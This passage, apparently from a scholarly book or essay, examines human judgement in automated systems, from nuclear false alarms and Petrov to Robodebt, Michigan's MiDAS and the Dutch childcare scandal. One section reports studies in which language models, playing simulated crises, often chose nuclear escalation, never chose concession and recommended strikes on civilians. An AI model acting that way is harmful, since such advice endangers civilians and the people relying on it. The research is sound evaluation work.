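Feenberg explains better than Marcuse how judgement gets into a machine, because he can point to owners, legislators and users who made particular choices. He also avoids Habermas's sharp line between technical and practical questions, since how thick to make a boiler wall is both. His view does not imply that everybody has an equal say. *Critical Constructivism*, a later defence of Feenberg's position, argues that capital's excessive power over how technology develops has led to the climate crisis and to information technology's threats to liberty.

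But a design can be political in two senses. It may help some people and harm others, or it may result from somebody's political judgement. Feenberg's boilers are political in both senses, because Congress and the owners knew that passengers were dying. The default threshold of 0.5 in an ordinary classifier might be political only in the first sense. It would affect thousands of tenants even if the programmer never thought about tenants and nobody in the office asked where the number came from.

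## Nuclear warning and strategic decisions, 1979–2026

An American satellite that watches for missile launches needs a threshold, like the benefit office's fraud score. It detects the heat of rocket motors, but other things in the atmosphere and on the ground can look similar. A lower threshold reduces the risk of missing an attack but can overwhelm operators with false reports. Senators Hart and Goldwater, who investigated a series of false alarms, called this balance a continuing problem in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). The military accepted many false reports and relied on officers to sort them out. In 1979 the officers conferred 78 times about signals that might have meant an attack on North America, all of which turned out to be false alarms.

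### The sequence and the clock

A Soviet land-based missile would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States. In 1980 the Americans planned to use that time as follows.

1. Satellites detect the launch almost at once, and radars on the ground pick up the missiles some minutes later.
2. Duty officers at four command posts compare the data in a "missile display conference". The posts are the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which runs the bombers and land-based missiles, the Pentagon's command centre, and its alternate in Maryland.
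3. If NORAD's commander thinks there may be a threat, a "threat assessment conference" brings in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
4. If the threat persists, a "missile attack conference" brings in the president, who decides whether and how to retaliate. The order then goes out to the forces.

Hart and Goldwater counted four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980. Nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference.

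The radars matter because they track solid objects instead of heat, so something that causes a false satellite warning will rarely cause a false radar warning too. Suppose, hypothetically, that satellites produce 70 false indications a year and radars produce three, each lasting five minutes. If the errors are unrelated, a satellite error and a radar error will overlap only about once in 250 years. This estimate doesn't hold if a single fault can cause both errors, for example in a computer that handles both sets of data.

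Waiting for confirmation also leaves less time to decide. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, reports that satellites give 25 to 30 minutes of warning and long-range radars about 15. If officials wait for the radars, confer for five minutes and reserve five more to send the order and launch the missiles, the president has five minutes left. Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later ran the CIA, said the president would have three to seven minutes to decide. A missile from a submarine near the coast might allow only three to seven minutes of warning in total.

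Wiener had worried about machines that act too fast for anyone to interrupt. Here the time pressure comes partly from the speed of the missiles and partly from a policy called launch on warning. The president is limited to five minutes only if he wants to launch his land-based missiles before Soviet warheads destroy them. Missile submarines at sea would probably survive, so a country that planned to absorb the attack before responding could give its president hours to think.

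### Choices already made

American presidents and their planners made that choice, and several related ones, long before any alarm. President Carter's Presidential Directive 59, signed in July 1980, kept the policy of not relying on launch on warning but told planners to give the president that option. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, thought that building such an option into war plans had weakened the older safeguard of waiting for proof that an attack was under way or had already happened.

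The president would also have to choose from options that planners had written. The first unified American war plan, completed in December 1960, made almost no provision for sparing China if the United States was at war only with the Soviet Union. General David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps, objected that a plan to kill so many Chinese people when China might not be in the war was not a good one. A president with five minutes to decide could hardly have rewritten the plan. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower had also authorised some senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack made it impossible to reach him.

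These are examples of relocation. The planners did not know what the war would be about, and citizens knew almost nothing of the plans.

### The false alarms

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command centre telephoned William Odom, military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. One of three west coast radars indicated with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. In his memo to Brzezinski that day, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), Odom recalled wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

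The procedures required the duty officer to bring Brzezinski, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs into the call. He considered it but held back, because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The rules did not give him that discretion, but he was right, because the radar had picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit.

On 9 November 1979, a simulated attack from a computer test appeared on NORAD's live warning display. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) relays Defense Secretary Harold Brown's report to Carter on what happened. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, and NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that it was false. But the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed the discrepancy within a minute, and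 a conference dismissed the attack as false in under six minutes. Meanwhile, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard.

Accounts differ on how far the alarm spread. Brown told Carter that no American nuclear force had increased its alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, writes that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Before the alarm, according to the National Security Archive's documents, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for running tests but was refused for lack of funds.

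The next summer's alarms came from a faulty chip that cost 46 cents. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message giving the number of attacking missiles, which was normally zero, and the chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's screen showed two missiles. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another of Brown's reports to Carter, the number soon jumped to 200, and six minutes after the first false reading it was 2,020. The Pentagon's screen later showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed. Three days later, NORAD ran the same equipment to find the fault and set off the alarm again.

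According to Hart and Goldwater, the officers did not believe the screens because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. SAC's bomber crews still started their engines, because SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert them at any indication of attack. The Air Force then changed the instructions so that, under most conditions, he had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors before alerting the crews.

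People further from the sensors had less information. Gates relates that Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems showed no launches. The hour and the numbers fit the June 1980 alarm better than the one caused by test data in November 1979, with which Gates connected the story. The November alarm came during the working morning.

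Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had not brought the country close to nuclear war. Officials from the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both could be true, since bombers can take off too early even when no one is about to order an attack.

Brown credited "human safeguards". But apart from the false display, the officers' information came mostly from other machines. A program can compare two sets of data, and NORAD later installed software to check that its outgoing messages matched the data used to produce them. The false alarms are good evidence for having a separate source of information and people with the authority to wait for it, but weaker evidence that the officers had some insight no program could have.

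The false alarms also do not show that officers would recognise a real attack. An officer who dismissed every warning without looking at it would have had the same perfect record. Hart and Goldwater raised part of this problem when they asked whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack that followed a stream of stray data. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied the alarms, argued that the same errors could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political crisis.

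### Petrov and Perimeter

Early on 26 September 1983, Soviet Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov faced a harder case, because this time the sensors themselves were wrong. He was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow when the satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently triggered the warning.

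Petrov later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, and that he distrusted the new system. He was an engineer and had helped write its operating instructions. Ground radar showed nothing, but it was too early for this to be strong evidence. He said he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even.

His superiors might have believed the warning. The National Security Archive (2018) published documents showing that senior figures in Soviet intelligence, the military and the Politburo feared a Western first strike that year. Soviet pilots had also shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing all 269 people on board.

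Petrov correctly judged a case that his instructions had not settled. This does not support the common claim that he alone prevented a nuclear war, because he had no authority to launch anything and the officers above him could have waited for radar evidence. His main reason was that a real attack would involve many more than five missiles. But the Soviet leadership feared a small, sudden strike aimed at itself, and five missiles could have been the start of one. Most of what is known about his reasoning comes from interviews he gave years later.

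The same fear led Soviet engineers to build Perimeter, a system for retaliating after the leadership was dead. The National Security Archive describes it as semi-automatic. If sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with political and military leaders was lost, a few officers deep in a bunker could launch rockets that would transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos. The journalist David Hoffman reported in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that the Soviets had considered a fully automatic version and rejected it.

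Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, later made a humane argument for it. A leader who knows that retaliation is certain can wait when a warning arrives, so he is less likely to start a war by mistake. On this view, automating the last step gives people more time to judge at an earlier one. But the officers in the loop could have judged very little. Sealed in a bunker, cut off from everyone and told that the conditions had been met, they would have had no way to learn who had attacked or whether retaliation could still achieve anything. Blair said he was uneasy that the system gave launch orders to so few people "with so much automation".

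### The Vincennes

Petrov rightly doubted a false alarm, but people can also disregard accurate data from a machine. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, took off from a nearby airport that the Iranian air force also used. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but men in the control room reported an F-14 fighter descending towards them. Captain Will Rogers had under four minutes to decide whether to fire. He ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed all 290 people on board the airliner.

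The Navy's investigation, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked correctly and that some of the crew, under stress in their first battle, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected. This is the reverse of automation bias, in which people follow a machine's advice despite evidence that it is wrong. However, Aegis's large screens showed no altitudes, so the crew had to read them off smaller displays and compare successive numbers to tell whether a plane was climbing.

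A fixed rule against firing on any climbing aircraft with a civilian code would have saved the passengers on Iran Air Flight 655. An enemy who learned of the rule could use the same code, which is one reason to leave the decision to a captain. But anyone who argues for human judgement in such decisions has to consider the mistaken decision to fire aboard the *Vincennes* as well as Petrov's correct judgement that a missile warning was false.

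### A lawsuit against launch on warning

In 1984 Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, sued the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, over who decides to launch nuclear weapons. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility backed the suit. At the appeal hearing, his lawyer asked the judges to declare the capability for launch on warning unconstitutional, according to the transcript of the Ninth Circuit's *Johnson v. Weinberger* (1985).

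The Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985) reports that he based his objection on Congress's authority to declare war. If the United States fires its missiles as soon as computers decide it is under attack, computers have in effect taken it into nuclear war. The objection also applies to the president, who alone may order a nuclear strike. If the president has time only to confirm what a screen shows, the warning system is exercising that power for him.

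The government could have answered that no computer would launch anything, since officers had to assess the warning and the president had to give the order. The courts never weighed the two positions. The district judge dismissed the suit in 1984 because it raised political issues that courts are not competent to decide. The appeals court upheld the dismissal in 1985 for a different reason, finding no evidence that the government had officially adopted such a policy.

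As a private citizen, Johnson had little chance of producing the evidence he needed to answer the appeals court, because US policy on launching on warning was among the country's best-kept secrets. The district judge had left the question to politicians, but voters could not debate a policy that the government would neither confirm nor deny.

### Promises of human control

Several nuclear-armed states have since publicly committed to keeping humans involved in nuclear decisions. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) counts seven of the nine nuclear-armed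 states that have made similar statements, all except Israel and North Korea.

These commitments differ in what they cover. The Biden–Xi statement covers only the final decision. The United States would have complied with it in June 1980, even while its screens showed 2,020 missiles that did not exist. The American promise also covers "informing" the president, which could include assessing a warning, but it does not specify which actions are critical. None of the commitments gives a president more time. Jensen and colleagues point out that large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, may still shape the assessments and options that reach decision-makers.

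### Simulated crises with language models

Researchers have begun to test how these models behave in simulated nuclear crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three of them against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers, in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to simulate an accident.

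| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

Each model played 12 games against its rivals and both sides of one game against itself, so the percentages are out of 14, and 7 per cent is a single case. Simulated accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars by turning a final nuclear warning and a more limited nuclear campaign into full-scale attacks. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne cautions that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so the effect of a deadline can't be fully separated from the effects of other details in the scenario. No model chose any of the eight options involving concession or surrender.

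Jensen and colleagues tested eight models on 151 expert-written scenarios about nuclear policy, half of them about escalation in a crisis. They varied which country the model was advising, and each model answered each version five times by choosing from a fixed list, giving about 380,000 answers in total. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of answers, and was also the most likely to choose no escalation.

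The gap between 1.9 per cent and Payne's 64 to 86 per cent arises partly because the studies count differently. Payne counted games in which a model used a nuclear weapon at least once, and his games averaged almost 16 turns. If the chance of use were a constant 1.9 per cent on each turn, the chance of at least one use in 16 turns would be 1 − 0.981¹⁶, or about 26 per cent. The rest of the gap may come from the different models, retaliation by opponents, or the design of a contest that each side was trying to win. The frequencies in these studies therefore do not estimate the likelihood of a real war.

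The instability of the answers may be the benchmark's most useful result for a government. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, although only the order of the options and the models' built-in randomness varied between runs. An official who gets a confident recommendation might have received a different one by asking again. Seven of the eight models also chose nuclear options most often when they were advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues note that such differences could be strategically appropriate, but their design cannot show whether they are.

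The choice of model also matters. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) measured attacks on civilian targets, rather than nuclear decisions, in 90 simulated conflicts. LLaMA-3.1 selected an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini-2.5. Drinkall concludes that choosing a model amounts to choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. A procurement office could make that choice while comparing prices, similar to the earlier decision to turn down NORAD's test computer.

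American forces are already trying out such tools. Drinkall describes Thunderforge, a Pentagon project awarded in March 2025 to a team that includes Scale AI, Microsoft and Anduril. It is meant to draft plans and test them in simulated war games, with human oversight. Scale AI, which also helped write the nuclear benchmark, therefore has a commercial interest in the subject. If a planning tool behaved like the models in Payne's games, it might never propose a concession, leaving a commander to think of one unaided. But neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues tested how a human decision-maker responds to a model's advice, so their results cannot show how often an officer or a president would follow it.

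## Automated welfare and tax decisions, 1980–2026

Welfare and tax offices decide millions of cases a year, and clerks used to decide most of them. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that such clerks make public policy, as do teachers, police officers and other public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion. A legislature may set the level of a benefit, but clerks determine who gets it through thousands of individual decisions.

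Lipsky also found fault with these "street-level bureaucrats". They have too many clients to treat each as an individual, so they invent shortcuts, and at worst they fall back on favouritism and stereotypes. Managers who try to take away their discretion often fail. In 1968 the Boston Housing Authority tried to integrate its housing projects racially by letting staff offer an applicant a place only in the three projects with the most vacancies. The plan did not work. Some staff wanted to keep the better projects for the elderly white tenants they had always favoured, so they told these applicants how to qualify as emergencies and left other people's files in the pile. Project managers also failed to report empty flats.

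Lipsky still thought discretion would survive, for three reasons. Many situations are too complicated to reduce to instructions. People want officials to be impartial but also to show compassion in special circumstances. And discretion helps workers respect themselves and helps clients believe that somebody in the office can do something for them. He wrote that society was not ready to leave decisions about people to "machines and programmed formats", although some offices had already begun to do so.

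### From the counter to the computer

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces this change in student grants and traffic fines. Grant officials in the Netherlands once knew many of their students and sometimes phoned to ask how they were doing. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They could award a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided the student could pay for his own education.

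The grants department began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. Before a computer could print a standard decision, officials had to sort cases into standard categories, which required collecting the same facts about everyone. Automating the last step therefore led the department to standardise the earlier ones. By the early 1980s officials mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's proposed decision. A 1986 law set out the assessment in detail, and from then on a person considered an application only if the student objected.

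Speeding fines changed more abruptly. Dutch police officers could once let a driver off with a warning, and prosecutors could reduce the fine if the driver proved that a road sign was missing. Under a system introduced in 1990, a camera photographs the number plate and a central office sends a fixed fine, usually without anyone looking at the case. Bovens and Zouridis report that drivers could no longer get a reduction for a missing sign.

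"From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies" (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) argues that discretion had passed to the system designers, lawyers and computer experts who turn a statute into a program. Designers at the Dutch student grant office, for example, interpreted the rules on students' travel expenses in a way that an administrative court later rejected. Politicians had approved the new laws and paid for the computers, but nobody had openly debated whether to move so much discretion from one group of officials to another.

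Bovens and Zouridis welcomed part of the change because a program can't take into account what an official might see from the window, such as who has a car. They cite research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, who found that decisions followed the law much better when an expert system supported them fully. Most errors occurred where the system covered only part of the decision and officials trusted it too much. A partly automated office may therefore be worse than a manual or fully automated one.

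Their argument applies to large offices that decide thousands of similar cases under "if this, then that" laws, and much less to laws that list several interests and require an official to weigh them.

### Turning a statute into code

Suppose a regulation reduces housing support by 30 per cent if the claimant shares a home with another earning adult, unless the arrangement is temporary. A programmer could begin with a decision table, which lists the conditions and what the office should do for each combination of answers.

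| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does another adult live there? | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Does that adult have earnings? | – | no | yes | yes |
| Is the arrangement temporary? | – | – | yes | no |
| Payment | full | full | full | 70% |

Writing the table exposes any combination that the drafters forgot. The programmer then needs data to answer each question. Earnings could come from last month's payslip or last year's tax return, which may give different answers. The office holds no data on whether a stay is "temporary", so the programmer has to invent a test, perhaps that the other adult has been at the address for fewer than 28 days. The last column then becomes an instruction to multiply the payment by 0.7 if there is another adult, that adult has earnings, and the stay has lasted 28 days or more.

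The cleaner in the earlier example has had her brother on her sofa for five weeks. If he has a job, she loses 30 per cent of her support under the 28-day test, but would lose nothing this week under a 42-day test. The programmer's choice of 28 days applies to every household in the country from the first day. A caseworker might also have chosen 28 days, but only for her own cases, and the cleaner could have argued with her.

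In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron argued that programmers who make such choices are making policy without the procedures that American law requires. An agency must normally give a person notice and a chance to be heard when it decides their case, and must normally publish a general rule and let the public comment on it. An agency that uses a program to decide cases is both making rules and applying them, but Citron found agencies providing neither protection. Some systems in Colorado and Texas kept no record of the facts and rules behind each decision, so an appeal body had little to examine.

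A hearing may not help much either, because hearing officers tend to assume that the computer is right. An expert could explain where the program goes wrong, but American courts decide how much procedure to require by weighing its cost against its benefit. Paying an expert $50,000 would look absurd if the error had cost one claimant $500. If the same error affected 1,000 people, they would have lost $500,000 in total, but a court that considers one claim at a time does not take that total into account.

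Programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system, one of which refused health cover to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income limits that the law did not contain. According to *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), programmers put errors into benefit systems more often through mistake or inattention than by design. A programmer who defines "temporary" as 28 days has judged what the word should mean, even if she gave it only a minute's thought. In the cancer cases, however, the legislature had already made the judgement, and the program overrode it without anybody deciding that it should.

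Citron also points out that computers can affect which policies an agency chooses. In Massachusetts, information technology specialists talked officials out of benefit policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate. A policy that required an official to consider each family's circumstances would have been at a disadvantage.

### Why offices want numbers

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that institutions adopt strict numerical procedures mainly to defend themselves against outsiders who distrust them. He called quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". Experts whose authority is secure prefer to rely on judgement. Victorian actuaries, for example, told a parliamentary committee that no fixed formula could replace an experienced man's assessment of an insurance company. The US Army Corps of Engineers was in a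 weaker position. Railways, power companies and rival agencies attacked its plans for dams and flood defences, and it responded by making its cost-benefit calculations increasingly uniform.

Porter's thesis explains why an office might want to conceal its judgement. A welfare agency that politicians accuse of being soft on cheats, and that claimants accuse of prejudice, can answer both by pointing to a formula. But outsiders sometimes have good reason for their distrust, as black families applying for housing in Boston did. Agencies also automate to save money, which has little to do with trust. According to Citron, Texas expected its automated benefits system to let it cut 60 per cent of its eligibility staff within two years.

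Researchers also disagree about how much discretion computers take away from front-line staff. Aurélien Buffat, in "Street-Level Bureaucracy and E-Government" (2015), divided the researchers into a "curtailment" camp and an "enablement" camp. The curtailment camp holds that the program fixes the questions and the permitted answers, so the clerk has nothing left to decide. The enablement camp holds that computers are only one influence on a clerk's work, and that both clerks and citizens can use them as tools.

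A case from before most offices had computers helps reconcile the two. American veterans' hospitals could treat outpatients only if they expected to admit them soon. Lipsky describes how doctors classified patients who needed outpatient care as soon to be admitted. When the hospitals began to allow outpatient treatment openly, the number of patients classified this way at one hospital fell from 122 to 73 in five months. A program that checked the doctors' forms would have found nothing wrong. Officials keep some discretion whenever they supply a fact that the program cannot check, but they lose it when the fact comes from another database, as when the Dutch grant office began taking income data from the tax authority.

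### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used data from the tax office and required claimants to supply whatever was missing. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, raised against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. The program used division and subtraction and did not learn from data.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the method.

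1. Take a person's income for the year from tax records.
2. Divide it by 26 to get an average for each fortnight.
3. Compare the average with what the person reported for each fortnight on benefit.
4. If the average is higher, invite the person to prove that they did not under-report.
5. If they fail to prove it, demand the money back.

In a simplified version, the benefit is A$600 a fortnight, less half of any income above A$100. One claimant earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and claims the benefit for the other 13, when she has no income. Another earns A$1,000 every fortnight of the year and claims the benefit for the last 13 while reporting no income.

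| | Honest claimant | Claimant who hid earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Income for the year | A$26,000 | A$26,000 |
| Average per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Real income while on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 a fortnight |
| Real overpayment | A$0 | A$5,850 |
| Debt by averaging | A$5,850 | A$5,850 |

At an income of A$1,000, the benefit falls by half of A$900, or A$450, which comes to A$5,850 over 13 fortnights. The second claimant owes this and the first owes nothing. Their annual totals are identical, so telling them apart required fortnightly records, not better arithmetic. The scheme covered income from as far back as the 2010–11 tax year, so a claimant might have needed payslips from a job that ended years before.

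Under Robodebt, a mismatch between a claimant's average and reported income was a good reason to ask questions. The scheme went wrong when officials treated a claimant's failure to answer as proof of a debt. Investigators had previously pursued far fewer cases and could ask employers for payroll records. Robodebt saved them this work by leaving it to claimants, who often had no way to get the records.

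Officials knew early on that averaging was probably unlawful. In November 2014, according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, received legal advice that averaging did not accord with the legislation. In February 2015 the Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, sent a minute to Scott Morrison, then the social services minister. The minute included Social Services' advice that "legislative change would also be needed", as *Justice for Robodebt* shows. Morrison authorised the two departments to develop the plan, which was to carry out 866,857 checks and save about A$1 billion.

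The proposal that a Cabinet committee approved on 25 March did not mention averaging or the legal obstacle. After a public outcry, the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017 and concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's second-ranking law officer, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law, and the scheme ended shortly afterwards.

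In July 2023 the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, found that Morrison had received a warning that averaging was contrary to the legislation and had taken no step to ensure that the departments prepared the legal changes. He rejected its findings. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the commission's conclusion that Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, knew the Cabinet proposal was misleading "but chose to stay silent".

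Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter. In 2026 the commission found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal. Serena Wilson of Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The commission made these findings on the balance of probabilities and did not refer either person to prosecutors, because it lacked enough admissible evidence. It found that the other four, including Morrison and Campbell, had not engaged in corrupt conduct as the law defines it, which does not establish that they exercised good judgement.

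Robodebt was therefore a case of concealment, from the Ombudsman and much of the Cabinet committee as well as from the public. Lawyers had advised that the scheme was not legal. The moral question received less attention. Holmes remarked on "how little thought was given to how it would affect welfare recipients", and officials seem to have spent far more effort on the savings and the legal risk than on what an unexplained debt would do to someone out of work.

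People at the review stage also judged correctly, but to little effect. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled in 2017 that an average alone could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other claimants could not use his reasoning. The Royal Commission recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important rulings of this kind and that departments bring them to senior officials' attention.

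The Robodebt Royal Commission also recommended that the government consider a single legal framework for automated decisions, with published algorithms, explanations in plain language and a body to audit the systems. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that the government agreed to consider both the framework and the auditor. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, argues that the reforms protect individuals' rights better than before but do little about the structural causes of such schemes. Publishing the algorithm would have exposed the division by 26, but it would not have removed the political demand for a billion dollars.

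### Michigan and the Netherlands

The American state of Michigan automated accusations of fraud. From October 2013 its unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS to look for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported. The program sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account that the person had stopped using after finding work. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, the program could record a finding of fraud. The agency then demanded the benefit back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds. In some cases the program spread a worker's earnings evenly over three months, which made it look as though the person had been working while on benefit.

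Fraud requires intent, and a missed questionnaire is poor evidence of it. The agency reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from the period up to August 2015.

| | Findings reviewed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

An earlier review found that 93 per cent of the 22,427 fraud findings the program had made alone were wrong. Staff may have worked on different kinds of case, so the lower error rate of 44 per cent for cases with human involvement does not prove that they caught half of the mistakes. Even 44 per cent is a very poor record. Michigan stopped making fraud findings by computer alone in 2015, and in 2022 it agreed to pay $20 million to settle a claim by people it had wrongly accused.

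In the programmed cases, nobody asked whether the individual claimant had meant to deceive. Somebody had instead made that judgement when setting the rules, by deciding that silence would count as guilt, which was a very bad decision.

People did more of the damage in the Dutch childcare-benefit scandal. The tax authority paid parents an allowance in advance and checked their entitlement later. Suppose a year of childcare costs €13,200, of which the state pays €12,000 and the parent €1,200. The parent can document only €12,900. Under a proportionate rule, the state would pay the same share of the documented cost, about €11,727, and the parent would return about €273. For years the authority instead held that a parent who had not paid her full share was entitled to nothing, and it would have demanded the whole €12,000 back.

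Tens of thousands of families got into trouble in this way, and many lost their savings, jobs or homes. The authority used a learned risk model to choose which applications to scrutinise, which the next section covers with other risk scores. But the all-or-nothing rule came from the authority's reading of a strict statute, and officials, ministers and judges all upheld it. The Council of State, the highest administrative court for such cases, maintained until October 2019 that the law left no room for a milder calculation, then found that the same law did. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the authority, advised that it had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow the advice.

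A parliamentary committee reported in *Unprecedented Injustice* (December 2020) that the authority, the legislature and the courts had all failed these parents. The government resigned the following month. The parents had needed a hardship clause to protect them from decisions made by people. Such clauses let an official depart from a rule when it produces a plainly unjust result, and Bovens and Zouridis had recommended them for automated offices in 2002.

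### The case for automation

Officials can also decide inconsistently, which counts against concluding from these cases that they should decide everything. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag compared asylum rulings by different American judges. In the Miami immigration court, one judge granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants and another to 88 per cent. Differences between the applicants are very unlikely to explain a gap of that size, so an applicant's life could depend on which judge got the case.

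In "Algorithm vs. Algorithm" (2022), Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai build a general argument on this kind of evidence. People tire, forget, and favour those who resemble them, and committees add other faults. A government office already follows a sort of algorithm made up of forms, rules and staff habits. Coglianese and Lai conclude that a digital system should have to outperform that existing process, and that it is unfair to compare it with an imaginary official who has perfect judgement and unlimited time.

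Speed also matters morally, because a family that waits eight weeks for a payment may fall behind on the rent even if the official who reads the file is kind. Automation makes some petty prejudices harder to act on. The Dutch girl who could sew would get the same grant as a boy unless someone was willing to write the difference into the program, and a lawyer might find it there.

The usual objection to automating these decisions is that a program repeats its mistakes. Suppose each of 1,000 clerks has a 5 per cent chance of misreading a new regulation. About 50 will misread it, and about 5 per cent of claimants will suffer. If a single programmer has the same chance of misreading it, there is a 5 per cent chance that every claimant suffers and otherwise none does. The expected number of victims is the same, but the program's error may be harder to notice. Disagreement among clerks may alert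 a supervisor, whereas the program's answers may look correct because they are consistent. However, an office can correct a program once for everyone, which it cannot do with a prejudice shared by a few hundred clerks.

The choice of which decisions to automate therefore matters. If a program wrongly approves a student grant, the treasury loses some money, which it may be able to recover, but someone wrongly found to have committed fraud can lose their home before anyone hears the appeal. An office could let the program approve claims by itself and require a person to investigate before refusing a claim or raising a debt. This would keep most of the gain in speed, since most claims in many schemes are straightforward. The experiments described later address whether the investigator would actually disagree with the program.

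Coglianese and Lai's test is sensible, but automated systems do not always pass it. In Australia, the earlier process was slower and recovered less money, and some people presumably kept benefits they were not entitled to. But the automated system that replaced it raised several hundred thousand unlawful debts.

### The law on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can also demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

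Public offices mostly rely on authorisation by law to make automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. The Netherlands, for example, allows automated decisions that are necessary for a public task and do not involve profiling (the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics). This covers speeding fines based on camera evidence. Article 22 therefore largely leaves national parliaments to decide how far an office may automate, which at least makes the choice public.

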